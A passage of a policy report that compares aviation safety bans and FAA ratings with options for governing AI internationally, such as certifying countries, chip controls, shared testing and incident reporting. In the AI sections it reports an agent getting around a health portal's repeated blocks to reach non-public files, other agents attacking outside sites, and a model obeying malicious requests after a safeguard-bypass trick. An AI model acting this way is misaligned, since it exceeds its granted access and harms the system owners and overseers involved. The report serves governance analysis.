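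The downgrade may have raised fares by preventing Mexican airlines from adding flights, but a search found no study of fares after a downgrade or ban. Share prices could give a cleaner measure of the financial damage, because researchers can compare an airline's shares with the market around the day of an announcement. *Market reactions to ESG sanctions in the European airline industry* (Agarwal and Efthymiou) examines how markets responded to 45 enforcement actions over environmental, social and governance matters. Most airlines under EU safety bans are probably too small to have traded shares, so the method would be little use for them.

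### What travellers say and what they do

The Commission published a Eurobarometer opinion poll alongside the list's June 2026 update. According to the summary carried by the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), half of Europeans know about the list, 12 per cent check it before flying, and only 8 per cent would still book a flight with a listed airline.

The last figure describes what people say they would do if they knew an airline was listed, but most travellers would not know. Of 100 people considering a banned airline outside Europe, about 12 would check the list, and 11 of those would change their plans. The other 88 would probably book unless they learned of the ban another way. Some would learn of it, since 66 per cent of travellers said that air safety information reached them. The number avoiding the airline would therefore be higher than 11, but probably far below the survey's 92.

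People who do know about a ban may also act differently from how they answered. Refusing an imaginary flight has no consequences, but in Nepal the alternative to a real one could be a long day on mountain roads. The summary doesn't give the sample size. It also omits the exact questions, so it isn't clear whether respondents had such alternatives in mind.

Booking records would be much better evidence. Researchers could compare bookings by European and other foreign tourists on the same domestic routes before and after a ban. If the list influences travellers, bookings by Europeans should fall more.

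Few people check the list before flying from Europe, but this matters little because the ban applies whether or not they have read it. It matters more when Europeans fly within a country whose airlines are banned, because the EU ban does not cover those flights. In its 2019 evaluation, the Commission found too little information to judge fully whether the list had succeeded in informing passengers.

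Passengers also may not be able to tell who operates an aircraft from the name on it. The European Commission notes that when a banned airline serves the EU with an aircraft wet-leased from another airline, the aircraft may carry the banned airline's branding. A cautious passenger could therefore refuse to board an aircraft whose actual operator is properly supervised.

### Suriname's two verdicts

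The FAA's list of 18 April 2025 put Suriname in Category 1, but the EU banned all of the country's airlines on 3 June. Suriname's oversight is unlikely to have collapsed in less than seven weeks, and the European team had already visited in February.

An outdated rating is the most likely explanation. The FAA's list is dated 18 April but doesn't show when the agency last assessed Suriname. As with Costa Rica, the assessment could have been many years old.

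The European team visited three airlines as well as the authority, while the FAA tends to concentrate on the airlines whose American services prompted its review. The FAA could easily have missed problems at a small airline with no flights to the United States.

The FAA's and the EU's assessments partly overlapped. The FAA also requires adequate laws, trained staff and enforcement, and the EU found serious faults in all three. The gap in inspectors' legal powers that the European Commission criticised dates from the 2002 aviation act. If the FAA assessed Suriname after that, it must have missed the gap or decided to accept it.

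The FAA and the EU rarely assess the same countries, so we can't infer from Suriname how often they disagree. After the June 2025 update, the EU had country-wide bans on 17 countries, of which only Suriname appeared on the FAA's April list. The EU had also banned airlines from two of the FAA's four Category 2 entries (22 from Russia and one from Venezuela), but none from the other two, Bangladesh and the Eastern Caribbean.

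The official in London should give the European decision more weight because it is based on a recent visit and detailed published reasons. The FAA could make such conflicts much easier to interpret by printing the date of the last assessment next to each rating.

### Is the EU list fair to African airlines?

Twelve of the 16 countries under country-wide bans after the June 2026 update are African, as are 89 of the 154 banned airlines. This could understandably look biased from Africa, especially since only EU member states vote on the Commission's proposals. In the list's first 12 years, the Committee approved every proposal unanimously, perhaps because the Commission prepared its cases well or because members were reluctant to challenge it.

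Africa's large share of the list does not prove bias, because African airlines have the highest accident rate and African authorities have the lowest ICAO scores for surveillance and for resolving safety problems. A test for bias would compare African countries with others that have similar scores and similar traffic to Europe. If the Commission banned airlines from the African countries more often, it would have to explain why. No such comparison was found for this report.

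Political influence is difficult to rule out because the EU's criteria set no numerical threshold. In the Eurobarometer survey, 75 per cent of respondents trusted the EU to update the list without political or economic influence, and 70 per cent considered the list effective. These figures measure Europeans' trust in the list and do not show that it is impartial, since few respondents are likely to have read the reasons for a ban and the survey included nobody whose airline was banned.

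The Commission's published reasons are better evidence. Tanzania's authority agreed to the European team's report, and Suriname's acknowledged that the team's findings were highly worrying. The Commission is therefore unlikely to have invented the faults in either country, but it may have been more lenient with an equally bad authority elsewhere.

The complaint about economic harm is stronger. People from affected countries told the European Commission's evaluators that a ban could threaten an airline's survival and make safety improvements hard to finance. According to the evaluation, listed airlines pay more for insurance and find it harder to raise money. They can also lose routes to non-EU countries that unofficially copy the EU's list. Other research has linked airlines' financial problems with higher accident rates, so a ban could make domestic flights more dangerous, at least for a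 while.

The Commission replies that it demands only compliance with international standards, and that meeting them is a normal cost of running any modern aviation system. This reasonably answers complaints about the cost of reform, but it is a poor answer to a well-run airline that loses income because its government neglects the aviation authority.

The evaluation concluded that the list's benefits largely offset its costs, but the only cost it quantified was that of running the Committee, about €2 million over ten years. It did not estimate what bans cost the listed countries and airlines. The 44 interviews included African regulators but no African airline.

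Some interviewees wanted the Commission to send warnings before it opened a formal investigation. The Commission says it already holds confidential talks with authorities whose oversight is slipping. These talks give a government time to correct problems before its airlines lose business, but meanwhile passengers buy tickets without knowing about the problems.

SIPRI called the list the "bluntest instrument" the Commission has for enforcing air safety standards. The case for using it is strong even without proof that it leads to reform. Passengers can't inspect an airline's training records, and admitting a dangerous airline could kill people, which is worse than the mainly financial harm of banning a safe one.

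That argument justifies a quick ban better than a long one, because the original evidence becomes less relevant and the losses add up as the years pass. The Commission should therefore have to send a new team to each banned country at least every few years, at the EU's expense, even if the government there has made little progress. A sound airline would then have a regular chance to show that it deserves an exemption.

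## How far these tools would work for AI

AI raises a similar problem of trust. A developer can train a model in one country, run it in data centres in several others and sell it almost anywhere, to people whose governments have never examined the developer. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), one of several papers that present ICAO as an example to follow, credits ICAO and its maritime counterpart with combining standards, risk-based oversight, incident investigation and compliance audits. An AI organisation could copy those functions, but it would lack some of the conditions that let governments enforce aviation standards.

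### What an aviation ban relies on

An aviation ban works best under four conditions. The air operator certificate identifies a responsible company. The aircraft has to enter the banning country's airspace, where officials can stop it. Both governments have accepted ICAO's standards as a minimum. Finally, the airline or its government values the market enough to change its behaviour, as when governments closed dubious cargo carriers to protect their larger airlines' access to Europe.

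The table tests these conditions on three kinds of AI system.

| Condition | Model served from abroad | Downloadable model | System that does harm abroad without being sold there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable operator | Usually the provider | The developer is known, but anyone can run a copy | Known only if somebody traces the harm |
| Place to stop it | Local customers, app stores and networks | The developer before publication, then every copy | The developer's own computers |
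| Agreed minimum standard | None worldwide | None worldwide | None worldwide |
| Market worth keeping | Yes, if the market is large | Less so if the model is free | Only if the developer sells something else there |

### A model served from abroad

Many AI models stay on computers that the provider controls, and users send requests over the internet. Such a provider is fairly similar to a foreign airline, since it has a name and paying customers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a foreign provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) must also appoint a representative in the EU.

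Blocking an AI service is harder than stopping an aircraft because a model can serve users in a country without physically entering it. A government has to give orders to the provider, its business customers, or the companies that run networks and app stores. Large firms would probably obey, but a determined individual could get around the ban by disguising their location. The ban could still be worthwhile if it kept a dangerous model out of hospitals and banks.

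Inspection is also harder. A country can search a foreign aircraft on its own territory, but it can only test a model running on a provider's servers abroad by sending it requests. Such a test has the same limit as a ramp inspection, because it shows how the model behaves that day but not how the developer trained it or supervises its staff. To learn more, officials need the provider's cooperation. The EU spent months seeking access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, before the company agreed in June 2026. A provider can also replace its model overnight, so test results may quickly go out of date.

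### Downloadable model weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help. Such a developer is more like an aircraft manufacturer than an airline, because everyone who runs a copy becomes an operator.

Officials can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, on rented cloud chips. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that the model matched American models about two months old on the developer's own figures, but one about eight months old in CAISI's tests, some of which are unpublished. An official in London could repeat this kind of check without visiting China.

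The difficulty is acting on test results once people have downloaded a model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI's testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American comparison models. Downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms had grown almost elevenfold since January 2025. Nobody can recall those copies, and users can modify them, so even a good test result covers only the original.

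A ban on an open-weight model has to target its users or the companies that host it. The developer gives the model away, so it may lose little money from a ban, although it could lose customers for its paid services.

### An AI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was using an internal model to research public spending on medicine. Republic World's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese* reports that the portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, and that the agent got around the blocks and reached non-public files.

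The damage seems to have been small. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI's review found that its agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but not patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

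A ban on the model's sale would not have prevented this case, because OpenAI was testing the model internally and no Australian had to buy or use it. The only practical places to stop the agent were at the portal and at OpenAI. Australia has some leverage if OpenAI wants to keep its other Australian customers, but a threat to exclude products over a research incident would be indirect and probably hard to carry out.

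Australia also depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened. The company found the activity in August, while reviewing its models' actions after another incident. It notified Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The notice went to a general mailbox that officials checked once a day, and the responsible minister heard of it a week later, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*.

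Albanese raised the matter directly with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. If AI were covered by an agreement like a typical air services agreement, Australia could also have demanded consultations with the US government about its oversight of the company. Australia began a forensic investigation, but OpenAI presumably holds most of the evidence about why the agent acted as it did, whereas a country investigating an air accident usually has the wreckage.

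Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found other incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside organisations while collecting data during tests. In May the agents tried to break into a university's digital library and a public data site, apparently without success. OpenAI has since announced a framework for reporting such behaviour faster, but as the developer it can rewrite that framework itself.

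### The missing minimum standard

The Chicago Convention's test is whether foreign requirements are "equal to or above the minimum standards". It would mean little for AI today because governments have not agreed on a worldwide minimum for how a developer should test a model, control its agents or report an accident. Australia and 21 other countries called for global oversight in September 2026, and Altman told the UN that the industry needs international evaluation standards, but these appeals do not settle what those standards should contain.

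Proposals have differed even on which models to regulate. One common measure is the number of calculations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A 2023 proposal suggested, as an example, requiring licences for models above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), written a year later, described a threshold a hundred times higher, 10²⁶, as the emerging standard. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so it would have needed a licence under the lower threshold but not the higher one.

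Governments have begun to share testing methods. British and American government testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after the model's release, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They called the results preliminary, and the way the model was hosted let them run only some of their tests. Joint testing can show what a model can do, but governments would still have to agree on how much risk to accept.

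### Do developers move to lightly regulated countries?

Airlines escaped the EU's early bans by moving aircraft to other countries' certificates. AI developers could do something similar by registering the company elsewhere, training the model elsewhere or not selling it in countries with strict rules.

A company gains little by moving its head office when a law applies to every seller. The European Commission explains that the EU's rules cover anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. A company could leave California for a country with no AI law and still face the same duties in Europe. But it might escape rules that California or the United States applies to its research, and those rules matter more for incidents like the one in Australia.

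Large AI training runs are expensive to move to another country. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest could need data centres drawing five gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Few lightly regulated countries could supply that much power quickly. A small company that modifies an open-weight model needs far less power and could move much more easily.

There is little evidence on actual moves. The main proposal for certifying countries warns that competition between states "could lead to a 'race to the bottom'" on regulation, but presents this as a danger to prevent, not a measured trend. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. This suggests they wanted to stay in the European market, but they signed before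 the EU could enforce the underlying rules, so their signing doesn't show how they will react to stricter enforcement.

A proper study would record where developers were based and where they trained and released their models, before and after a new rule, and compare them with developers the rule did not affect. This would be harder than tracking banned airlines, because a modified copy of a model can appear under a new name and has no equivalent of an aircraft's serial number to identify it.

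### Certifying countries and restricting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed adaptation of the aviation system to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that, like the FAA's programme, would certify countries rather than individual companies or models. The IAIO would check whether a country had adopted the international standards in law and could reliably enforce them.

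In one version, each country would require licences for powerful models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Developers would have to submit information about a new model before creating it. Data centres would have to refuse service to unlicensed developers and report customers training the most powerful models.

Member countries would enforce certification by banning imports of products that use AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop selling that country specialised chips. Suppose Britain joins, and a country with one large AI developer fails its assessment. A British hospital could not buy the developer's service, or a German scanner whose software relied on it. The developer would have a strong reason to lobby its government for better oversight, much as airlines do under a country-wide ban.

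The organisation could also make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. If Britain kept buying from the uncertified country, Britain would risk losing its own certificate. An EU airline ban puts no such pressure on other countries.

An earlier paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), called for an international AI organisation with its own binding legislative and enforcement powers. Trager and colleagues instead leave enforcement to national trade laws, which seems more realistic because ICAO has never had the power to ground an airline. A shorter summary of their proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggests starting with just a few major players.

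The evidence that such a system would make AI safer is limited. Trager and colleagues note that air accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in traffic. But aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly over that period. Trager and colleagues also cite research that found treaties linked to trade or finance were more likely to achieve their aims. This supports their choice of enforcement, although governments may use trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

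After a 2016 audit, ICAO helped Kyrgyzstan resolve a significant safety concern, and this assistance has been presented as a success. But the EU kept banning all Kyrgyz airlines until June 2026. Solving the most urgent problem did not make the country's aviation authority reliable, and an AI organisation could make the same mistake if it certified a country for correcting a few prominent faults.

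### Objections and later proposals

The import ban would be hard to enforce because buyers often can't tell which AI went into a product. A company might use an uncertified model to write part of its software and then delete every trace of it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Governments could first apply the ban to direct sales of the most powerful models, which are easier to identify, and extend it to scanners and other finished products once suppliers keep better records.

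A country-wide certificate would also treat careful developers the same as careless ones in the same country. The proposal partly addresses this by letting the organisation monitor companies directly when their government asks. To address it fully, the proposal would need to let a well-run company sell abroad while its country remained uncertified, much as the EU exempts two Angolan airlines from its ban on the country's carriers.

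Secrecy creates a more serious conflict. International inspectors who learned how a leading developer trains its models could leak that knowledge to rivals. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave company inspections to national regulators, as a "firewall". But foreign governments would then see a certificate without the evidence behind it, as they do in aviation. The IAIO could reduce the problem by observing national inspectors on less sensitive tasks, but it would still have to accept some of their conclusions without checking the evidence.

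Trade law is probably less of an obstacle. The paper argues that its exceptions for safety and national security would allow the restrictions, as long as they didn't discriminate arbitrarily. It also acknowledges a debate over whether existing trade agreements cover AI at all. With an agreed standard, a government could more easily defend a ban by pointing to a specific failure instead of a general suspicion of foreigners.

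The system would exclude military AI, as many national laws do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found recurring exemptions for defence and national security across its sample. Rules for these uses are often unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they exist. The Chicago Convention also excludes military aircraft, but military and civilian AI are harder to separate because a developer may supply the same model to a defence ministry and to the public.

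Later proposals rely more on hardware. Belfield suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to monitor national AI rules. Under the plan, countries without a certified system would not be able to import advanced chips. Chips are easier to stop than software because they are physical, and many steps of the supply chain have only one to three companies that can carry them out. The plan depends on the best models continuing to need huge amounts of computing power, and Belfield says it would be less appealing if this changed.

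Chip controls would also do little about a model that already exists, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that international proposals depend on technology that governments cannot yet rely on, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Officials can still count chips and inspect data centres, but they would learn only that a large training run was possible.

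### What governments already use

Four kinds of measure already in force for AI resemble parts of the aviation system. They differ in what is judged and in whether better safety would help the target.

| Measure | What it judges | Consequence | Can the target escape by becoming safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | A model and the company that provides it | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes |
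| US federal order against DeepSeek | A company, largely because of its country's laws | Removal from civilian agencies | Only partly |
| CAISI evaluations of Chinese models | A model, although its country is the reason for the test | Published results | A later model can score better |
| US-led chip controls on China | A country | No access to some advanced chips | Not through better AI oversight alone |

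None of the four assesses how well a government supervises its AI developers, so AI has no close equivalent of the FAA's ratings.

The EU's powers, in force since 2 August 2026, come closest to EASA's authorisation of individual airlines. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a provider, evaluate the model with outside experts and require changes. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, which Christoph says would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A company can also be punished for refusing to answer, so it can't safely leave the office to find its faults without help.

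The European Commission says it will start with technical discussions and use formal powers if these aren't enough. A provider can also offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. TAAG's case showed that an accepted plan doesn't guarantee results, so the AI Office should test whether a promised safeguard works before it closes a case.

The office also has few staff for this work. Fortune (2026) reported that it was hiring 38 more people to monitor AI companies, while a study that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. The office does have fewer companies to supervise than a weak aviation authority. Belfield counted five to ten leading developers, which would give each about four to eight of the new staff. But people who can evaluate these developers' models are scarce, and the office must also deal with smaller providers.

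The American order against DeepSeek applies only to federal civilian agencies. It told them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had, including other companies' products built with them. The Department of Homeland Security issued the order in late July 2026 but didn't publish it until October. The department has no authority over the military or intelligence services, as Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026) explains, although the Defense Information Systems Agency had already banned DeepSeek in January 2025. Private users are unaffected, and DeepSeek's open models are still widely available in the United States.

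According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, the department's reasons include Chinese authorities' access to company data and possible security flaws in the models. DeepSeek could fix security flaws but has no power to change Chinese law. The data concern applies much less to an open-weight model that an American agency runs on its own computers. A more precise order might have treated this use separately, but agencies would then have had to check every installation. Tracking other companies' use of DeepSeek is already a major challenge, according to *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026).

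CAISI's evaluations are more useful to other countries because they include detailed results. But the American commerce secretary presented the first DeepSeek report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", and CAISI has orders to study Chinese models. The measurements may be accurate, but foreign officials would trust them more if CAISI published equally critical reports on American models, or if testers from a third country repeated the tests.

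The United States and its partners also bar China from some of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. China would not regain access just by supervising its developers better, so the controls give it little reason to improve supervision. CAISI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months. This doesn't show whether the controls work, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them.

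### What capacity-building would mean

A small country with no leading AI developer needs people who can judge the models its hospitals and ministries want to buy, the legal power to refuse a model, and someone who reads incident reports promptly, but it doesn't need its own version of the EU's AI Office. In Australia, a rich country, the minister learned of OpenAI's email a week after it arrived. The affected portal was also an old system, and the minister has asked officials to move its data to a better-protected one. The delay and the old system are both much cheaper to fix than a shortage of AI experts.

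*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that help with regulation could also give countries better access to AI, since future rules may keep powerful systems out of places with inadequate oversight. Trager and colleagues would have the IAIO monitor companies for governments that can't do so themselves. Those governments would still have to impose penalties, so they would need the legal power and political will to act on a bad report.

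Testing is easier to share than airline inspection because the same model can run in many countries. If 20 countries each tested the same ten models a year, at 500 hours per test, they would need 100,000 hours in total. A shared team would need 5,000, plus perhaps 50 hours per model in each country to check local languages and uses, for a total of 15,000. That saves 85 per cent of the work, but a mistake by the shared team could mislead all 20 countries.

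Outsiders would also need a way to tell whether the help worked. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries' AI governance in tiers. For AI agents, a country can reach the middle tier with policy arrangements alone, while the top two tiers also require regulatory action. One indicator of cross-border cooperation is whether the national accreditation body belongs to an international recognition arrangement, which a country could meet without employing any AI inspectors. Because the ratings rely on public searches, they are reasonable for comparing published rules but are poor evidence of whether anyone enforces them.

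### When the most powerful states have the leading developers

Aviation bans mostly affect countries with little power to retaliate. The leading AI developers are mainly American and Chinese, and a country that excluded them could suffer more than the developers would. Britain can do without Air Zimbabwe, but British companies would lose a lot if the government barred every American model because it distrusted American oversight.

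Governments may also retaliate. Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that when the DeepSeek order became public, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of using national security as a pretext and promised "all necessary measures" against any substantive harm. A regulator under such pressure may hesitate to act even on strong evidence.

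The powerful states can withhold their technology too. In October 2026, China proposed limits on exporting certain advanced models, and the White House wants to help decide who gets access to American ones. Smaller countries may therefore worry more about losing access to good models than about keeping dangerous ones out.

Trager and colleagues recognise that the major powers' interests diverge more in AI than in aviation. They suggest reserving seats on the organisation's board for the most advanced AI countries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would give them influence over the standards they would be judged by. If either left, its trading partners would have to choose between enforcing the rules and keeping access to its technology. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key state left, others might follow.

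In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China, the EU and others grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. They could act against a powerful country's product because they shared a specific concern about one model and had other aircraft to use. This is an encouraging precedent for AI, because governments could exclude a particular AI model more easily than a whole country's industry, at least while customers had a good alternative.

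### The case for borrowing and the case against

The case for borrowing these tools is strongest for models that companies sell openly. A shared list of restricted models, with published reasons, would be better than separate national decisions that nobody can compare. Small countries could use the list without repeating the tests. A government could also ban a dangerous model from hospitals, just as it can ban a dangerous airline, without first proving that the ban would make the developer reform.

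The main argument against these tools is that banning a model in one country leaves many people there exposed to its use elsewhere. Passengers can avoid most of the risk from a bad airline by not flying with it, but someone in London can't avoid an attack carried out with a model that Britain has banned if the attacker runs it abroad. Market restrictions are therefore weakest against some of the most serious harms, and a certificate could give officials false confidence that they had dealt with those harms. For these harms, oversight has to reach the developer before it releases a model, or even before it tests an agent on the open internet.

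Bans on whole countries seem the least promising tool to copy, because no government is likely to enforce one consistently against the United States or China. The safety clause in air services agreements is a better starting point. An AI version could require each government to make its developers monitor their agents, report foreign incidents to a named contact within three days of discovering them, and preserve the records for investigators. It could also give the affected country a right to consultations within 30 days. Under such a clause, the Australian government would have learned of the Medicare case in August or at the very start of September. It could have learned of it in June only if OpenAI's monitoring had been better.
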